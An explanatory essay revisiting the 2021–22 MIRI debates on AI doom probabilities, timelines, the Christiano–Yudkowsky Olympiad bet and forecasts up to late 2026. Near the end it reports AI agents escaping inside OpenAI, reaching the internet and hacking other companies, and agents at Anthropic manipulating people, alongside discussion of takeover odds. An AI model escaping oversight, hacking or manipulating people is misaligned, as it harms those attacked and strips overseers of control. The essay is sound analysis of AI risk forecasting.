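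His argument is stronger when people search for a solution, because a small error about each candidate becomes a large error about whether a solution exists. If each attempt has a probability P of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. Someone who wrongly gives each number a 25% chance of being both even and odd will conclude there is a 68% chance of finding such a number among four.

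Shah agreed that a search like this produces systematic errors. He gave the example of someone with ten alignment plans that all rely on the same feature of the world, which that person thinks has a 10% chance of being real. Ten independent plans with a 10% chance each would give about a 65% chance that at least one works. But these plans all fail if the feature is absent, so the chance is no more than 10%. Shah said he didn't reason this way, and suspected it wasn't quite the mistake Vaniver had in mind either.

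They also disagreed about real technologies. Vaniver cited an analysis of cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells in tanks called bioreactors. According to the analysis, the industry's projections assume simultaneous progress on all requirements, even though some call for much bigger bioreactors and others for much smaller ones. Shah conceded that his method would be too optimistic in such a case if he didn't know about the conflict.

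Shah's counterexample was OpenAI Five, a program that learned to play the team video game Dota 2. Beating good players seemed to require long-term planning, teamwork, an understanding of cause and effect, and a way to cope with hidden information and a huge number of possible moves. Shah said everyone thought it highly improbable that one algorithm would show all of these, and even OpenAI expected to need a special method for planning at several levels. But a standard learning algorithm with a few adjustments to the training was enough. Someone who gave five such abilities a 50% chance each and multiplied would have put the chance of getting all five at about 3%.

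This is close to the multi-stage fallacy, which Soares thought had made doom look too unlikely in Carlsmith's report. Shah's example shows that multiplying can also make success look too unlikely, so neither side can rely on the arithmetic alone. The thread didn't settle the more important question of whether the properties of a safe and powerful AI conflict, like the requirements for a bioreactor, or arise together, like the skills of OpenAI Five.

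Shah thinks about which features are compatible, fills in the details of some scenarios to look for contradictions, and tries to choose features that depend less on each other. For example, a guess about the number of AGI developers a few years before the critical period depends much less on timelines than a guess about the number in a given year.

Vaniver still thought people's usual tools for thinking about AGI give overly optimistic answers, and that the consequences of being wrong made this worth more attention than its probability alone would justify. He thought Shah treated it as a minor consideration. He was partly guessing at how Yudkowsky thinks, and said he'd be interested to hear Yudkowsky describe it himself.

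### Why Yudkowsky withheld dates

Yudkowsky distrusted numbers for timelines as well. His essay "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines", published in December 2021, is a fictional dialogue about forecasts such as Cotra's "biological anchors". Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation training a transformative AI would take, and then estimated when somebody could afford it. Yudkowsky argued that such forecasts tell us very little, because an AI won't use computation the way a brain does.

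He also gave more personal reasons in the essay. He thought naming particular years harmed clear thinking, and feared that any probabilities he put on his intuitions would be worse than the intuitions themselves. He also worried that talking about timelines was bad for people's mental health. He came closest to giving a date when he admitted that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050.

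Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, published a reply that month. According to *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, he argued that Cotra's report offers a soft upper bound on when AGI will arrive rather than a best guess at the year, and that it doesn't assume current deep learning will lead to AGI. He also thought that the predictions of Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had made similar comparisons with the brain decades earlier, looked good in hindsight. If Karnofsky is right, a rough method can still be informative, and Yudkowsky's objections justify wide error bars more than they justify giving no forecast.

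A forecast without dates is also hard to score. Christiano complained in the thread that his own view lets him answer many more questions than Yudkowsky's does, if only with probabilities, "rather than bailing with 'the future is hard to predict'". Vaniver suggested that Yudkowsky's scenarios may be definite about some things and leave others open, so that Yudkowsky and Christiano want to bet on different questions.

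Ngo had earlier raised a similar objection, saying he wanted to see impressive advance predictions from Yudkowsky's theory of goal-seeking. Yudkowsky replied that people can reasonably ask a theory of gravity to predict a new planet, but with calculus or probability theory they ask only whether the mathematics fits the case. Ngo answered that calculus is so clearly defined that anyone can check whether it fits, and that he couldn't yet do this with Yudkowsky's idea. Yudkowsky's reply is also weaker as a defence of withholding dates, because the arrival of AGI is an event, like the discovery of a planet.

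Yudkowsky was willing to bet on some questions, and had bet with Christiano on the Mathematical Olympiad. But the claims that matter most for P(doom) are harder to bet on. When Yudkowsky predicted that optimistic researchers would become pessimists once events proved them wrong, Shah offered to bet on it. Shah withdrew the offer when it became clear that the event Yudkowsky had in mind was a superintelligence killing everyone.

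## What have they said since, and how do the figures look in December 2026?

Of the five, Christiano has given the most numbers since the thread, and his timelines have changed a lot. Yudkowsky and Soares have restated their view more publicly. Shah and Ngo have said less that can be compared directly with their 2022 answers.

### Christiano: much shorter timelines

In February 2022, a few weeks before the AMA, Christiano put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 25%. He mentioned the figure in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), a post about a wager with Yudkowsky.

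In April 2023 Paul Christiano published separate estimates for several things that people mean by doom. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, charts them. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15 points for AI systems that people build and seven for smarter systems that AIs build later. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same period.

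Any of these could be called his P(doom), and one reader had thought his number was closer to 20% than to 50%. About 11 of the 20 percentage points for mass death came from takeovers, and the other 9 came from other causes. Adding those 9 to the 22 for takeover gives 31, so roughly 15 of the 46 points are for futures that go permanently wrong without a takeover or mass death.

Christiano said readers should treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next. He was also unsure how hard the problem is. He put the chance that human-built AI would take over at 15%, but thought it would be about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover.

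His statements from late 2026 are about a much nearer future. In September, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". By then Christiano had led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and he now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November he gave a podcast interview and a series of public lectures, and journalists reported several different figures:

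- A one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government exists within a year. This comes from Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, the page for the podcast.
- About a 10% chance of an AI takeover within a year, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.
- "Maybe 20 percent" that within a year misaligned AI stops people from living normally, because they are dead, enslaved or suffering collateral damage. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes this from the lectures.
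- "Something like a coin flip" of a takeover if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, also from Wilkins. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) gives a similar figure over three years, if AI companies take no proactive steps.

The 10% and the 20% are compatible, because AI could do enormous damage without taking over. If a takeover within the year requires the superintelligence in the 33% figure, and the 10% and 33% assume the same pace of development, the chance of takeover given superintelligence is about 10% ÷ 33%, or 30%. That isn't far from his 22% in 2023, and the coin flip is close to his old 50% for a world that makes no effort.

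Most of the visible change is in when he expects the danger. His overall estimate has probably risen too, since he told the lecture audience that the risk stays "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. He also told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes AIs will find a solution while they are rapidly improving themselves.

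### Yudkowsky and Soares: the same claim

On 1 April 2022, a month after the AMA, Yudkowsky announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". His pessimism was real, though the date made some readers wonder whether the post was a joke. He measured dignity by improvements in humanity's odds of survival, giving the example of a project that doubles them from 0% to 0%. In June he published "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect alignment to fail. He wrote in it that he would accept an AGI that did one world-saving task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

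Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) said Yudkowsky "seems to think >90%" and listed Christiano at 10–20%. The word "seems" suggests that Yudkowsky's figure was still a guess.

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will kill everyone. This claim is conditional, like Soares's 2021 estimate of about a 90% chance of doom given AGI by 2070, and doesn't cover how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or when. Someone could accept the claim and still have a low P(doom) if they expected governments to stop anyone from building one.

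A year later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) did not soften the claim. It celebrated "still being alive and fighting" and reviewed events since the book came out. By its account, AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. It also described a similar incident at Anthropic in which agents manipulated people. It complained that OpenAI didn't disclose its incident until the end of July, and that the incident turned out to be much worse than the company's first announcements implied.

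### Shah and Ngo: fewer figures

Shah was the lead author of Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper on technical AGI safety, which called it "plausible" that powerful AI would arrive by 2030. He gave the same year in the thread, but the forecasts aren't the same, because "plausible" could describe a 10% chance or a 50% chance. The paper also has many authors, so it doesn't show whether Shah's own timelines had changed, and it gives no P(doom).

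In May 2023 Ngo, who worked at OpenAI until November 2024, proposed describing AI by the length of the tasks it can do. A one-hour AGI beats most human experts at most intellectual tasks when the experts get an hour for each. Ngo thought the systems of the time were close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from one-hour AGIs. By 2025, according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents could automate software tasks that take people hours. That fits Ngo's guess for programming, but his definition covers most intellectual work. His forecast is about the path to AGI and doesn't imply a P(doom).

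| Person | Later statement | Condition | Change since the thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Nov 2026: takeover about 10% within a year, about 50% on the fastest path | The 50% assumes developers go as fast as they can | Much shorter timelines, probably higher risk |
| Yudkowsky | Sept 2025: superintelligence would kill everyone | Someone builds it with methods like today's | No sign of a change |
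| Soares | Sept 2025: the same, as co-author | The same | No sign of a change |
| Shah | Apr 2025: powerful AI by 2030 is "plausible" | None | Unclear; P(doom) is a gap |
| Ngo | May 2023: one-hour AGI in a couple of years | None | Nothing in the thread to compare; P(doom) is a gap |

### The Olympiad bet

The clearest test of anything in the debates is a bet that Christiano and Yudkowsky made in November 2021 about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. They bet on whether an AI built before the contest could reach the gold standard within the time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each, and about 8% of them win gold.

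Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16% after emailing him. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky didn't state a number for that.

The stake in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* was credit as a forecaster, which Christiano measured in bits:

- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit.
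- If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92 ÷ 84), or about 0.13 bits.

One bit means someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A commenter thought this was far too much for a question that neither man had studied closely. Christiano agreed it was a poor rule to follow here and moved the calculation to a footnote.

The two looked for a better bet among events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Yudkowsky had suggested several events that sounded more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano didn't expect that either until after humanity had faced the alignment problem.

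Shortly before the July 2025 contest, the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45%. Christiano set out on its page how he would judge the result. There would be no partial credit, the AI had to submit one final proof for each problem, and its developers couldn't adjust it after seeing the questions. He also wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he'd expected.

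OpenAI announced a gold-level score on 19 July, and Google DeepMind followed two days later. Each company's AI solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that Olympiad coordinators graded DeepMind's proofs. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's. The market resolved to "yes" with Christiano's confirmation, so Yudkowsky won the bit.

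*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a round-up of reactions, includes a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao that extra time, parallel attempts and choosing the best of several answers can greatly improve a score. He said comparisons therefore mean little unless the testers disclose their methods in advance. Christiano's rules dealt with many of these issues before the contest, though they allowed an AI to generate many candidate proofs and choose among them.

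Neither AI solved problem 6 in 2025, so Christiano's prediction about the hardest problem held up. It had nearly failed a year earlier, when DeepMind's specialised systems solved problem 6 and reached the silver standard. But Christiano's rule was to use problem 3 instead if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as they were that year, and the systems didn't solve problem 3. They had also needed two to three days of computation.

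### What the bet says about takeoff

Christiano had written in advance how he would react to losing. He thought a gold medal might raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his chance of a hard (fast) takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that AI progress depends more on engineering effort and less on smooth gains from scaling. His odds of a hard takeoff would go from 3:7 to 1:1, so he was treating a gold medal as a little over twice as likely in a world headed for a hard takeoff as in one that wasn't. He said he'd update less if an AI won gold in only some of the years without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

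He gave good reasons not to give the result much weight. The bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he'd never worked in. Few people had been working on automated theorem proving, so there was hardly a trend to extrapolate, and his prediction of smooth progress applies to crowded fields. The two men were also optimistic about similar methods.

The actual contest was even less informative. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that an Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but that year's had one extremely hard problem and five easy or medium ones. Earlier AI systems had already solved problems as difficult as those five. The main advance was reliability, since the models wrote five complete proofs without a logical gap. On a more typical set of problems, the same models might have missed gold or shown that they could solve something harder.

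The medal does show that some forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. In 2021, Alexander Wei, who later led OpenAI's effort, predicted that AI would score 30% on MATH by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic. MATH is a set of much easier competition problems.

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed a better test of takeoff. Christiano said it would seriously challenge his view if a clever insight from an uncrowded field produced a big AI application. He expected anything close to transformative AI to come from a field with much more investment than language models had in 2021. So far this looks right, since the leading systems descend from those language models and some of the world's richest companies are competing to improve them.

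But Christiano could be right about where AGI comes from and wrong about how much economic warning there would be. The four-year doubling of world output that he expected as an early sign hasn't happened. When discussing a possible bet on this in 2022, he said Yudkowsky could win if, for example, growth reached 50% in one year after less than 10% the year before. Christiano now thinks superintelligence is possible within a year. If it did arrive and quickly transformed the economy, growth would jump in roughly that way, so his latest forecast leaves a good deal of room for Yudkowsky's side of the takeoff argument. Christiano could still be right about output if factories, laws and supply chains held growth back for several years.

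### Shah's 2030 beside current forecasts

Shah's estimate of a 10% chance of AGI by 2030 now looks late compared with several prominent forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI progress to speed up greatly in 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks, a higher bar than most definitions of AGI.

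| Forecast | Level of AI | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Shah, March 2022 | AGI | 10% by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |

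Others are a little more cautious. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) recorded in October that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought AGI was two to three years away, or late 2028 to late 2029. In a June interview summarised by Reed (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving said full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. None of these people is answering exactly Shah's question, but all of them treat AGI before the end of 2030 as much more than 10% likely.

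The AI Futures Project's forecast also changed quickly. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had hardly changed. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Even in the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model, the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November had been less than 4%.

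That is a large surprise, and it should shorten timelines. It also shows how much the new forecast depends on a single estimate. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speed-up was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and the group's own methods gave dates from early 2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), which collects reactions to METR's report, has a section on the many people who remain sceptical.

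Recent short-range forecasts have tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress, though. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed predictions for 2026 that were only months old. By early March, a forecast of how long a software task AI could handle looked clearly too conservative. The author later thought that a prediction that AI would fail to get a paper into a top mathematics journal had also proved wrong, but on closer inspection that case was more ambiguous.

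### What would count against these numbers

If AGI arrives before the end of 2030, that won't refute Shah's 10% estimate. A single event can't show whether a forecaster's 10% estimates come true about one time in ten, but it can favour one forecaster over another. Suppose someone else had given AGI by 2030 a 50% chance in 2022. If it arrives by then, the result favours that person over Shah by a factor of 50 ÷ 10 = 5, or about 2.3 bits. If it doesn't, the result favours Shah by a factor of 90 ÷ 50 = 1.8, or about 0.85 bits. They would also have to agree on whether AGI had arrived, and Shah's answer didn't define it.

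P(doom) is much harder to test. Nobody has built the kind of AI that the participants' estimates are about, so humanity's survival to December 2026 is about as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Shah's and gives almost no reason to prefer either. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, and if AGI arrived safely, that would only slightly improve the record of someone who had said 20%.

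Smaller events can still test the reasoning behind the figures. The escaped agents of 2026 fit Shah's expectation that AI would fail in small ways first, but OpenAI's slow disclosure is some evidence for Soares's expectation that people would waste such warnings. It is harder to tell from outside whether developers have fixed the cause, as Shah hoped.
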